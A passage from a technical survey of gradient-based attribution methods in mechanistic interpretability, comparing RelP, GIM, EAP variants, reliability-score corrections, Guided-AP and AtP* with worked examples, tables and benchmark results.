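Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, short for relevance patching, keep the activation difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, with a separate rule for each kind of operation. Most of the rules aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer. In practice the researcher runs an ordinary backward pass but tells the software to treat certain quantities as constants:

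- In layer normalisation, the number that the layer divides by stays fixed.
- In attention, the attention weights stay fixed.
- In activation functions, which neurons apply to their inputs, the local slope gives way to the ratio of output to input.
- Where the model multiplies two signals in a gate, each gets half the credit.

At an input of −1, GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has an output of −0.159 and a slope of −0.083, so the ordinary gradient implies that raising the input lowers the output. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, 0.159. If patching changes the input to 0, the output rises by 0.159, which matches RelP's estimate exactly, while the gradient's estimate has the wrong sign. If patching changes the input to 1, the output rises by 1.0, but RelP gives an estimate of 0.32 and the gradient gives −0.17. Using the ratio amounts to approximating the function with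 a straight line through zero, so RelP works best when the patched value is near zero or the function is close to linear.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. They measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the effects of activation patching. RelP did better, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. This result is strong evidence that plain gradients can fail badly on MLP blocks, but it comes from one task with three templates that differ in little more than their first word. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less compute.

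The attention rule gives no score to a head for affecting where later heads attend, because it holds attention weights fixed and so passes no credit through queries and keys. In IOI, some heads work this way, by changing where the name movers attend. A researcher studying such heads should check whether the software applies the rule.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) passes gradients through the attention weights. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for components that can replace each other. Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we remove the attention score of one of the first two positions, softmax (the function that turns scores into weights that sum to one) shifts that position's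 weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

Gradients have the same problem. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the underlying score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k(g_j-g_k).$$

When all positions with substantial weight carry similar information, each difference $g_j-g_k$ is either close to zero or multiplied by a tiny weight, so the gradient nearly vanishes. GIM recomputes the weights at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes them more even. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 at a temperature of 2. The third position, which carries different information, then counts for more, and the gradient for the first score at least doubles.

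GIM also holds the divisor in layer normalisation fixed and halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with $X=3$, a query of $4X=12$ and a key of $5X=15$. The product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero reduces it by 180. The gradient-based estimate of this change is 360, because it counts the full product once through the query and once through the key.

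RelP is meant to approximate patching one component at a time, and GIM to approximate changing several interacting components together. So a low correlation with single patches counts against RelP but not necessarily against GIM. One weakness of GIM is that its temperature change has no derivation. Edin and colleagues chose it by trying techniques and keeping those that best matched the effects of removing components together and gave faithful explanations.

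In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method that needs no corrupted prompt. They trace the logit of a chosen token back through the model with one forward and one backward pass, and they report better faithfulness than existing methods. However, EAP uses the corrupted prompt to isolate one behaviour, so the newer method's scores are less specific to a single behaviour than EAP's.

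### How far the formulas disagree

Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the same data. The configurations differed in the gradient formula, how scores are combined across prompts (sum or median), and what replaces the clean activations (corrupted or mean activations). For each task, they measured every circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most central of the set. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap was sometimes below 0.1. The table shows some of the lowest values across three models, and its last column is calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

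| Model and task | Configuration | Edges | Edges in median circuit | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | EAP-IG over inputs, median across prompts | 10 | 28 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | EAP-IG over activations | 17 | 28 | 0.098 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | Clean-corrupted | 9 | 6 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | Clean-corrupted | 448 | 7 | 0.016 | 7 |
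| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG over activations | 5 | 20 | 0.042 | 1 |

These numbers are less alarming than they look because the circuits are very small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they have between 3 and 33 edges. For the clean-corrupted circuit on IOI, one more shared edge would have raised the index from 0.071 to 0.154. The lowest value in the table reflects only a difference in size, because the 448-edge circuit contains all seven edges of the median circuit. Other cases are real disagreements. For example, the five-edge circuit in GPT-2 small shares only one edge with the median circuit.

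Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits with little overlap often had nearly the same circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. On greater-than, six of the seven configurations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, which could mean that several different circuits work equally well. On IOI, however, the errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, so every circuit gave a different answer from the model on most prompts. None of these circuits explains the behaviour, so similar errors among them are little evidence that different circuits work equally well.

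Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a better test of disagreement because their circuits are larger. They ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models, took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples, and built each task's circuit from the components that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples. On the same example, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, which means they would share about 37% of their components if they were equal in size. The index was 0.16 for individual MLP neurons.

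By comparison, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so changing the formula altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Part of the reason may be that EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components has about 23, and if nearly all of those are MLP blocks, it includes most of the model's MLP blocks whatever the task. EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers than RelP did.

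Much of the disagreement seems to arise in MLP blocks. Jafari and colleagues found some of their largest improvements there, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also found that MLP blocks account for much of the disagreement between methods' rankings. But neither the correlation of 0.36 nor the overlap of 0.23 shows which formula is closer to the truth. To determine that, researchers would need to intervene on the components the formulas disagree about.

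### Standings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods on fixed models, tasks and corrupted prompts. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The main score, CPR, is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's components or edges to all of them.

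In the first results, attribution methods and learned masks did better than other approaches. A learned mask is a set of weights, one for each component or edge, trained to show which parts the model can do without. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a competition that used the benchmark, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. So checking stability may also improve faithfulness. In 2025, Edin and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for GIM on the public test set.

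By September 2026 a learned method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), led the benchmark, according to its developers, Arora and colleagues. They report a score of 5.6 on the secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr starts every edge at a score of zero. At each training step it draws a random circuit size $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring edges, mixes corrupted activations into the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, the scores have to work for circuits of every size.

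Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step produces, on average, a version of the integrated gradients formula with all scores shifted by a constant. Further training accounts for how edges work in combination. They also cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that some attribution methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing when used to predict how a model responds to local changes in its input. The theorem describes the worst case, but it is a reason to train scores directly for their intended use.

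A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. It does not mean that they reproduce the model's behaviour almost three times as well as the runner-up's circuits. MAttr's training maximises the logit difference, which CPR also uses to measure faithfulness, so the method optimises something very close to what the benchmark measures.

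Arora and colleagues themselves note that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than 50% of the model, while circuits below 10% account for only about a tenth of the range. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They propose a second measure, compactness, which tracks how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr also performs well on compactness, which is better evidence for circuits of the size researchers usually study.

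### What speaks for each formula

EAP is still reasonable for a first look at a large model because it is simple and approximates single patches directly. It is a poor choice if the output measure saturates, and it does not work with KL divergence. The clean-corrupted average fixes some of these failures with very little compute, so a large gap between its scores and EAP's is a useful early sign that the gradient varies.

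When the model is small enough for many passes, EAP-IG over inputs is a reasonable choice because it has the longest track record, which makes new results easy to compare with earlier work. Conductance needs the same passes and has a better theoretical basis, so it is usually worth computing both. EAP-IG over activations can move activations one at a time, which is useful mainly for studying *how* a component's effect builds up between the two prompts. Patching the component takes less compute if only the size of the effect is needed.

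RelP suits large models in which MLP blocks matter, provided that its rules cover the model's architecture. GIM is better for finding a group of components that jointly produce a behaviour, including backups that patching one component at a time would miss. Learned masks take this joint approach further, but they need training and depend on the loss, so they are most useful when the researcher can state exactly what the circuit should preserve.

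The choice matters less if the researcher applies two formulas that fail for different reasons, such as EAP-IG and RelP, with the same prompts, output measure and circuit size. Components that rank high under both are safer candidates for the circuit, though both formulas could still be wrong about them. If the researcher can run activation patching on only some components, those that rank high under just one formula are good choices.

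## Checking gradient scores against real interventions

When two formulas disagree about a component, activation patching can show which is right, but there are too many components to check every case this way. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion MLP neurons if each neuron is counted once per token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). A researcher therefore needs to know which gradient scores to distrust and where a limited number of exact patches will help most.

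### The error, term by term

Suppose a patch moves an activation gradually from its current value $a$ to $a+\delta$, and let $f(t)=M(a+t\delta)$ be the output measure after a fraction $t$ of the move. The true effect, $f(1)-f(0)$, equals the average slope of $f$ along the way. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start, $f'(0)=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$. If the slope changes at a constant rate $f''(0)$, its average is $f'(0)+\tfrac12 f''(0)$. The rate can change too, which adds a remainder $\Phi$:

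$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how fast the slope for the activation's $i$th number changes as the $j$th number changes. These derivatives depend on every later layer, so the curvature comes from the rest of the network as well as from the component itself.

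For small patches, the second-order term makes up most of the error. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples this term but increases the remainder about eightfold, so for large patches the remainder can become the larger of the two.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate and call the result the reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M\cdot\delta|}.$$

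The score's name is misleading because a high score means an unreliable estimate. At a score of 0.1, the second-order term is a tenth of the estimate. Above 1, the term is larger than the estimate and can reverse its sign.

The full Hessian is usually too large to compute. For one position in GPT-2 small's residual stream, which holds 768 numbers, it has almost 590,000 entries. But the score needs only the product $H\delta$, known as a Hessian-vector product, which takes one extra backward pass:

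1. Compute the gradient $g$ with an ordinary backward pass, and tell the software to keep its record of that calculation.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$ entry by entry and add the products, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. Because $\delta$ is constant, the result is $H\delta$.
4. Multiply $H\delta$ by $\delta$ in the same way to get $\delta^\top H\delta$.

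The activation in the first worked example of attribution patching has $\delta=(-0.5, 0.4)$, a gradient of $(2, 1)$ and an estimated effect of −0.6. If the Hessian has rows $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, then $H\delta=(-1.6, -0.5)$ and $\delta^\top H\delta=0.6$. Half of that is 0.3, so the reliability score is 0.5, and adding 0.3 to the estimated effect gives a corrected estimate of −0.3.

This is the computation needed for one component. Zhang and Wang describe getting the products for all components from the same extra pass, which raised the time per prompt on Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. However, that pass uses every component's $\delta$ at once, so each component's share includes its interactions with the others. Suppose the output is $x$ times $y$, and both fall from 1 to 0 between the prompts. The gradient estimate for patching $x$ alone is −1, which is correct. The joint product adds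 0.5, half of the interaction between $x$ and $y$, so the estimate becomes −0.5. Avoiding this error requires a separate product for each component.

### An attention head with two keys

If a head attends to only two positions, softmax gives the first a weight of $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the attention score of the first position minus that of the second. Suppose the output measure is this weight, and patching the first position's key changes $s$ from 5 to −1. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, so the true effect is −0.724.

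At $s=5$ the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.00665 and a second derivative of −0.00656. With $\delta=-6$:

- The gradient estimate is $0.00665\times(-6)=-0.040$.
- The second-order term is $\tfrac12\times(-0.00656)\times 36=-0.118$.
- The reliability score is $0.118/0.040\approx 3$.
- The corrected estimate is $-0.040-0.118=-0.158$.

The high score rightly marks the estimate as untrustworthy, but the corrected estimate still misses 78% of the effect. Most of the fall happens around $s=0$, where the curve is steep, and the curvature at $s=5$ gives little information about that region.

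Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction deals with this by splitting the patch into $K$ equal steps. At the start of each step, it computes a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla_a M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right],\qquad a_k=a+\frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

| Steps | Backward passes | Estimate | Error relative to true effect |
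|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.158 | 78% |
| 2 | 4 | −0.724 | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | −0.773 | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | −0.745 | 3% |
| 10 | 20 | −0.730 | 1% |

The result with two steps is exact only by coincidence, because the first step underestimates its part of the fall by 0.063 and the second overestimates its part by the same amount. From three steps on, the error is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number of steps, as the theory predicts. Comparing two values of $K$, such as 5 and 10, is therefore safer than relying on one.

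The second-order terms are not essential to this repair. Ten ordinary gradients, taken at the midpoints of ten equal steps, require the same number of backward passes as the five-step correction and give −0.726. Zhang and Wang compared the two approaches with this number of backward passes on nine combinations of model and task. They found no statistically significant difference on seven, and the multi-step correction did better on the other two.

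The same curve shows two other problems. If the patch runs in the opposite direction, from −1 to 5, the true effect is 0.724 and the gradient estimate is 1.18. Adding the second-order correction makes the estimate worse, at 2.82. If $s$ starts at 0 instead, the second derivative there is zero, and so is the reliability score. But the gradient estimate for a patch to −6 is −1.5, which is impossible because the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero. A low score indicates an accurate estimate only if the remainder is also small.

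### Screen, flag and correct

Zhang and Wang propose a three-stage workflow. The researcher screens all components with attribution patching, flags those with a reliability score above a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

Flagging saves compute only if the next stage takes more compute than the reliability score did, as a multi-step correction or an exact patch may. The score already contains the one-step correction, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, so anyone who has computed it for every component can add the correction everywhere with no further compute.

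The threshold also matters. At 0.3, Zhang and Wang flagged 7–19% of the components in three models for correction and reduced the median error by 10–30%. Correcting every attention head in the same models reduced the median error for heads by 72–90%. At 0.3, most components keep their original scores, which limits how much the median error can fall.

In GPT-2 small, the workflow caught a large error in the attribution patching estimate for L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4). This head belongs to the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, where it attends from each token to the one before it. Its true effect over 50 prompts was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, although its top 20 included the other 19 heads in the true top 20. The reliability score for L4H11 was 1.32, well above either threshold, and one correction raised the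 estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected estimate still missed almost half of the head's effect, and a circuit built from the ten highest-ranked heads would have left it out. Patching L4H11 directly would have taken 50 forward passes and measured its effect exactly.

Zhang and Wang's most prominent result, the 72–90% reduction in error, is the median over all heads according to their detailed results, although their main text presents it as the reduction for the five components with the largest effects. For those five, one correction step reduced the error by only 4–62% in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task. In another, IOI in Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%, and it took several steps to bring it back down (18% with five). In the remaining combination, greater-than in Gemma 2 2B, the error fell by 92%, but it is safer to disregard this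 result because, according to a footnote, the model's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, which the task needs as single tokens. The correction therefore helps less with the components that matter most for a circuit than the 72–90% figure suggests.

The multi-step version usually led to better circuits. On the public test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, edge scores with five-step corrections beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang completed. The exception was IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and the five-step correction had 2.15.

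### How good the warning is

Zhang and Wang also tested how well the reliability score picks out bad estimates, using 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. An estimate counted as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The AUC was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With a threshold of 0.3, they flagged 40% of the components. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad, but these included 89% of all the bad ones. In approximate numbers, calculated from these percentages:

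| | Bad estimate | Good estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.3 | 518 | 922 | 1,440 |
| Score 0.3 or below | 64 | 2,096 | 2,160 |
| Total | 582 | 3,018 | 3,600 |

So the score is more useful for identifying good estimates than bad ones. Most flagged estimates were good, but only 3% of unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16% of all estimates.

The results were much better in a second analysis, in which Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of $\delta$, and separately by the size of the true effect. The AUC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters of both divisions in every model they tested. The components in the lowest quarter hardly change between the prompts or hardly affect the output. For these components, the score divides one tiny number by another, and a large relative error may be negligible in absolute terms. The pooled test includes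 them, which probably explains much of the gap.

The table supports this explanation. If the scores were randomly ordered within both the flagged and unflagged groups, the AUC would still be about 0.79. The actual AUC is lower, so in at least one group, higher scores tended to go with better estimates. Near-zero gradient estimates could cause this because they can make the score very high. On this evidence, the score works better as a yes-or-no flag than as a way to rank components.

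The figure of 0.97 comes from comparing components only with others in the same quarter, so it doesn't show that one threshold suits all of them. Researchers also don't know the size of a component's true effect until they have patched that component. They do know the size of $\delta$ from the start, so they can set aside the components that barely change and apply the score to the rest.

### Correcting scores from a few exact patches

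Patching one component takes a single forward pass, while a separate Hessian-vector product for it takes a forward pass and two backward passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed both options on MLP layers of Gemma 2 9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. On IOI, correcting 256 neurons with separate products took 18.7 seconds per layer. With five steps, the correction took 169 seconds, longer than the 125 seconds needed to patch all 14,336 neurons exactly.

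Their alternative, Guided-AP, uses exact patches to learn how wrong the gradient scores are. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of their gradient scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, eight from each group, and record each neuron's error (true effect minus gradient score).
3. Patch the highest-scoring neurons among the rest until the total reaches 256.
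4. Replace the score of every patched neuron with its true effect, and add the median of the 64 errors to every other score.

This correction works because many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. The median is important because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.60, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.14, far too large a correction for a typical neuron. On the same samples, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

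On Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the highest-scoring neurons for the same amount of time. The errors were small to begin with, though. In the timed IOI comparison, the total error was 1.47% of the total effect for plain attribution patching, 1.29% after patching only the highest-scoring neurons, and 0.95% with Guided-AP. Both Guided-AP and patching only the highest-scoring neurons found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to every unpatched score also leaves their order unchanged, unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value. Guided-AP therefore mainly makes effect measurements more accurate and does little to change which components go into a circuit.

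Zhang and colleagues also used exact patches from some prompts to correct scores on others, for attention heads in two Qwen models. A head's errors tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so averaging over more prompts does not remove the recurring part. When the researchers split their calibration prompts in half, the errors in the two halves correlated at 0.57 to 0.81.

They measured 1,600 effects on 50 calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its average score on 100 new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% without any exact patches on the new prompts. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it increased the error by 52%. They chose which heads to patch on each calibration prompt by the size of the gradient score, so each head's errors were measured on prompts where it scored high and may not have been typical. The method is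 also worth the compute only in a long analysis. For 100 prompts, using the same compute to patch the highest-scoring heads was better in every setting, and for 1,000 prompts it was better in ten of twelve.

### How many patches to run, and where

In a small model, the researcher can patch every attention head. For GPT-2 small, this takes 14,400 forward passes for 100 prompts, while patching every edge takes more than twice as many for a single prompt pair. Sampling is necessary for neurons, edges and larger models.

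Researchers should first patch the components they plan to include and those just below the cut-off, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. The exact patches show which effects were overestimated, so those components can be removed. Verification misses components whose effects are badly underestimated, because they rank too low to be patched. For example, a check of the top 20 would have missed L4H11, which ranked 27th.

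A second set of patches should therefore cover the whole range of scores, including the lowest. About 64 patches per layer is reasonable for neurons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, samples of 32 or 64 were better than 16, and 128 gave no consistent improvement. Heads and MLP neurons need separate samples because their typical errors can differ widely. Zhang and Wang found median errors of about 4% for heads in Pythia-410M and 35% for neurons patched before their activation function.

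The sample has to include low-scoring components because errors among the highest-scoring ones are not typical of the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding the median error of the 256 highest-scoring neurons to all the other scores. On IOI in Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average error to 1.93 times its unadjusted value. With the representative sample and the same total number of patches, the average error fell to 0.83 times its unadjusted value.

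A sample of 64 neurons gives a good idea of the typical error, but it can easily miss a rare, large one. If none of 64 randomly chosen neurons is badly underestimated, up to 4.6% of the layer could still be, at 95% confidence. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that is more than 650.

To look for rare misses, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest, with all the components in a subset patched at once. Each forward pass then provides some information about every remaining component. Suppose the output measure changes by −0.9 on average when a subset includes a certain neuron, and by −0.6 when it doesn't. The neuron's estimated effect is −0.3. With enough subsets, the researcher can calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect the ranking missed. Each pass can use a different prompt pair, so the number of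 passes doesn't multiply with the size of the dataset as it does when patching components one at a time.

The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. This assumption is doubtful for heads that can replace one another. Exact patches of single components can miss these heads too, so a researcher who suspects that one head backs up another should patch both together.

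## How the parts of a transformer distort gradient scores

Most of a transformer's operations are linear and cause no error in gradient estimates. The errors come from a few nonlinear ones, mainly the softmax in attention, the activation functions in MLP blocks and the division in layer normalisation. Measurements by Zhang and Wang show that the effect of these operations depends on where the researcher takes the score.

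| What the researcher patches | Models | Median error of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B | 4–7% |
| MLP neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4–6% |
| MLP neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 small | 33–35% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small | 42–45% |
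| Output of a whole MLP block | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% |

These are medians over many components, most of them unimportant for the task, so they say little about the largest errors.

### Saturated attention

When one position has nearly all of a head's attention, the gradient with respect to the head's queries and keys is close to zero, even if replacing a query or key would send the attention elsewhere. This happened in the earlier example with two keys.

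Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia-12B. They patched every query, key, value and head output on a prompt pair in which the model names the country of a city, and compared the true ranking of these components with the ranking estimated by attribution patching. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight considerably.

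Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the queries. Run the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
2. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights the head would have after the patch.
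3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, and add the products.

With $s_j$ for the clean weight on position $j$ and $s'_j$ for the recomputed one, the score is

$$\sum_j (s'_j-s_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}.$$

In the two-key example, this gives the exact effect, because the output measure was the attention weight itself. Keys take more work, since one key affects the attention from every later position. Patching one key changes only one term in each softmax, so the old weights can be updated rather than recomputed. Doing this for every key takes time proportional to the square of the prompt's length, whereas recomputing all the weights each time would take time proportional to the cube. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

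The correction covers only the softmax of the head whose query or key the researcher patches. It leaves the scores of head outputs unchanged, even when those outputs matter because they change where a later head attends. The score of L4H11, the IOI head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of seventh, would therefore not change. Edge scores have the original problem too, because an EAP edge into a query or key passes through the receiving head's softmax.

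Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* reduced the median error for head outputs in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence about the original method because they wrote their own version, which by their description changes the backward pass through the softmax instead of recomputing the attention weights.

### Before or after the activation function

An MLP neuron computes a number $z$ from the residual stream and applies an activation function $f$ to it. A researcher can patch either $z$ or the result, $a=f(z)$. The true effect is the same, because setting $z$ to its corrupted value also sets $a$ to its corrupted value. The gradient estimates differ:

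$$\text{before: } M'(a)\,f'(z)\,\delta, \qquad \text{after: } M'(a)\,\bigl[f(z+\delta)-f(z)\bigr],$$

where $\delta$ is the change in $z$ and $M'(a)$ is the slope of the output measure with respect to $a$. Both estimates treat the rest of the model as linear, so any difference in accuracy comes from the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it.

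Like the query-key correction, scoring after the activation function computes the nearest nonlinear operation exactly. It needs no extra compute because the two forward passes already produce the values of $a$. It was also more accurate than Zhang and Wang's one-step Hessian correction. In Pythia-2.8B, applying that correction to scores taken before the activation function left a median error of 15.6%, more than twice the error of plain attribution patching after the function.

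This choice is not available for edges into an MLP block. An edge patch changes the block's input, so the activation function always lies between the patch and the output. An accurate score would require recomputing the function for each such edge.

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which takes a single number. Many newer models use gated units, such as SwiGLU in Llama and Qwen and GeGLU in Gemma. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, applies an activation function to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the results. This adds another source of error, because a patch to the block's input changes both factors, and a gradient at one point leaves out the product of the two changes. GIM halves gradients to reduce the same kind of error. Scoring the neuron after the multiplication avoids this error.

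Zhang and Wang scored individual neurons only in models with GELU, so their comparison does not show how large the gating error is in practice. The 46% error for Qwen's MLP blocks does not show this either, because they patched each block's output, which comes after the gate.

### Local and whole-network curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that errors come mainly from the downstream network's response rather than from the nonlinear operation at the patched component. They compared two curvatures for each neuron. Local curvature, $f''(z)$, describes the activation function alone, while whole-network curvature describes how the output measure bends as $z$ changes. Whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and almost uncorrelated with local curvature ($r=0.04$). Correcting the scores with $f''(z)$ gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

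For neurons, this comparison is less conclusive than it appears. By the chain rule, whole-network curvature is

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=M'(a)\,f''(z)+M''(a)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The activation function contributes $M'(a)f''(z)$, but the local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, leaves out $M'(a)$. The correction therefore has the wrong scale, and the wrong sign whenever $M'(a)$ is negative. It could fail badly even in a model with no other nonlinear operation.

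Their other measurements suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. Most of the error disappears when they score neurons after the activation function instead of before it, although the rest of the network stays the same. They also scored neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the final normalisation and linear operations separate a neuron's output from the logits. With the raw logit as the output measure, scores taken before the activation function still had an average error of 33%.

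The conclusion is much stronger for head outputs and the residual stream. A head's output passes through only linear operations before it joins the stream, so all of the error in its score arises downstream. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the curvature changes along a head's patch, which governs the error that remains after a Hessian correction. The median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if the error depends on how many nonlinear operations remain. They found no such trend in Gemma 2 2B.

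A local fix is worth using when the nearest nonlinear operation causes the error, as with queries, keys and neurons before their activation function. Scoring a head's output requires a method that accounts for the later layers, such as gradients at several points, a Hessian correction or an exact patch.

### When two paths cancel

A small downstream error can hide an important component if the component's effects along different paths nearly cancel. A component's direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream alone, while its indirect effects pass through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the component's score is about zero.

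AtP\* deals with this using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the component above is in the first layer of a four-layer model and its indirect effect runs only through the third layer, the scores are:

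| Blocked layer | Remaining paths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Direct and indirect | 0 |
| 3 | Direct | 1.00 |
| 4 | Direct and indirect | 0 |

The final score is 1.00/3, or about 0.33, which is more than three times the true effect but high enough to put the component on the list for exact patching.

Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks GradDrop corrected most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which means that indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation of this kind can't explain it. (Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.)

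GradDrop takes as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. It is most useful for a single prompt pair, because cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt and averaging absolute scores over many pairs already reduces it. For a whole dataset, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the query-key correction for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons scored after their activation function.

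### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation seemed a likely cause of the downstream errors because it comes before every attention and MLP block and again before the output. It subtracts the mean of the numbers in the residual stream and divides them by their standard deviation. The division is nonlinear, and it makes the gradient vanish in one direction because doubling every number in the stream also doubles the divisor, which leaves the result unchanged.

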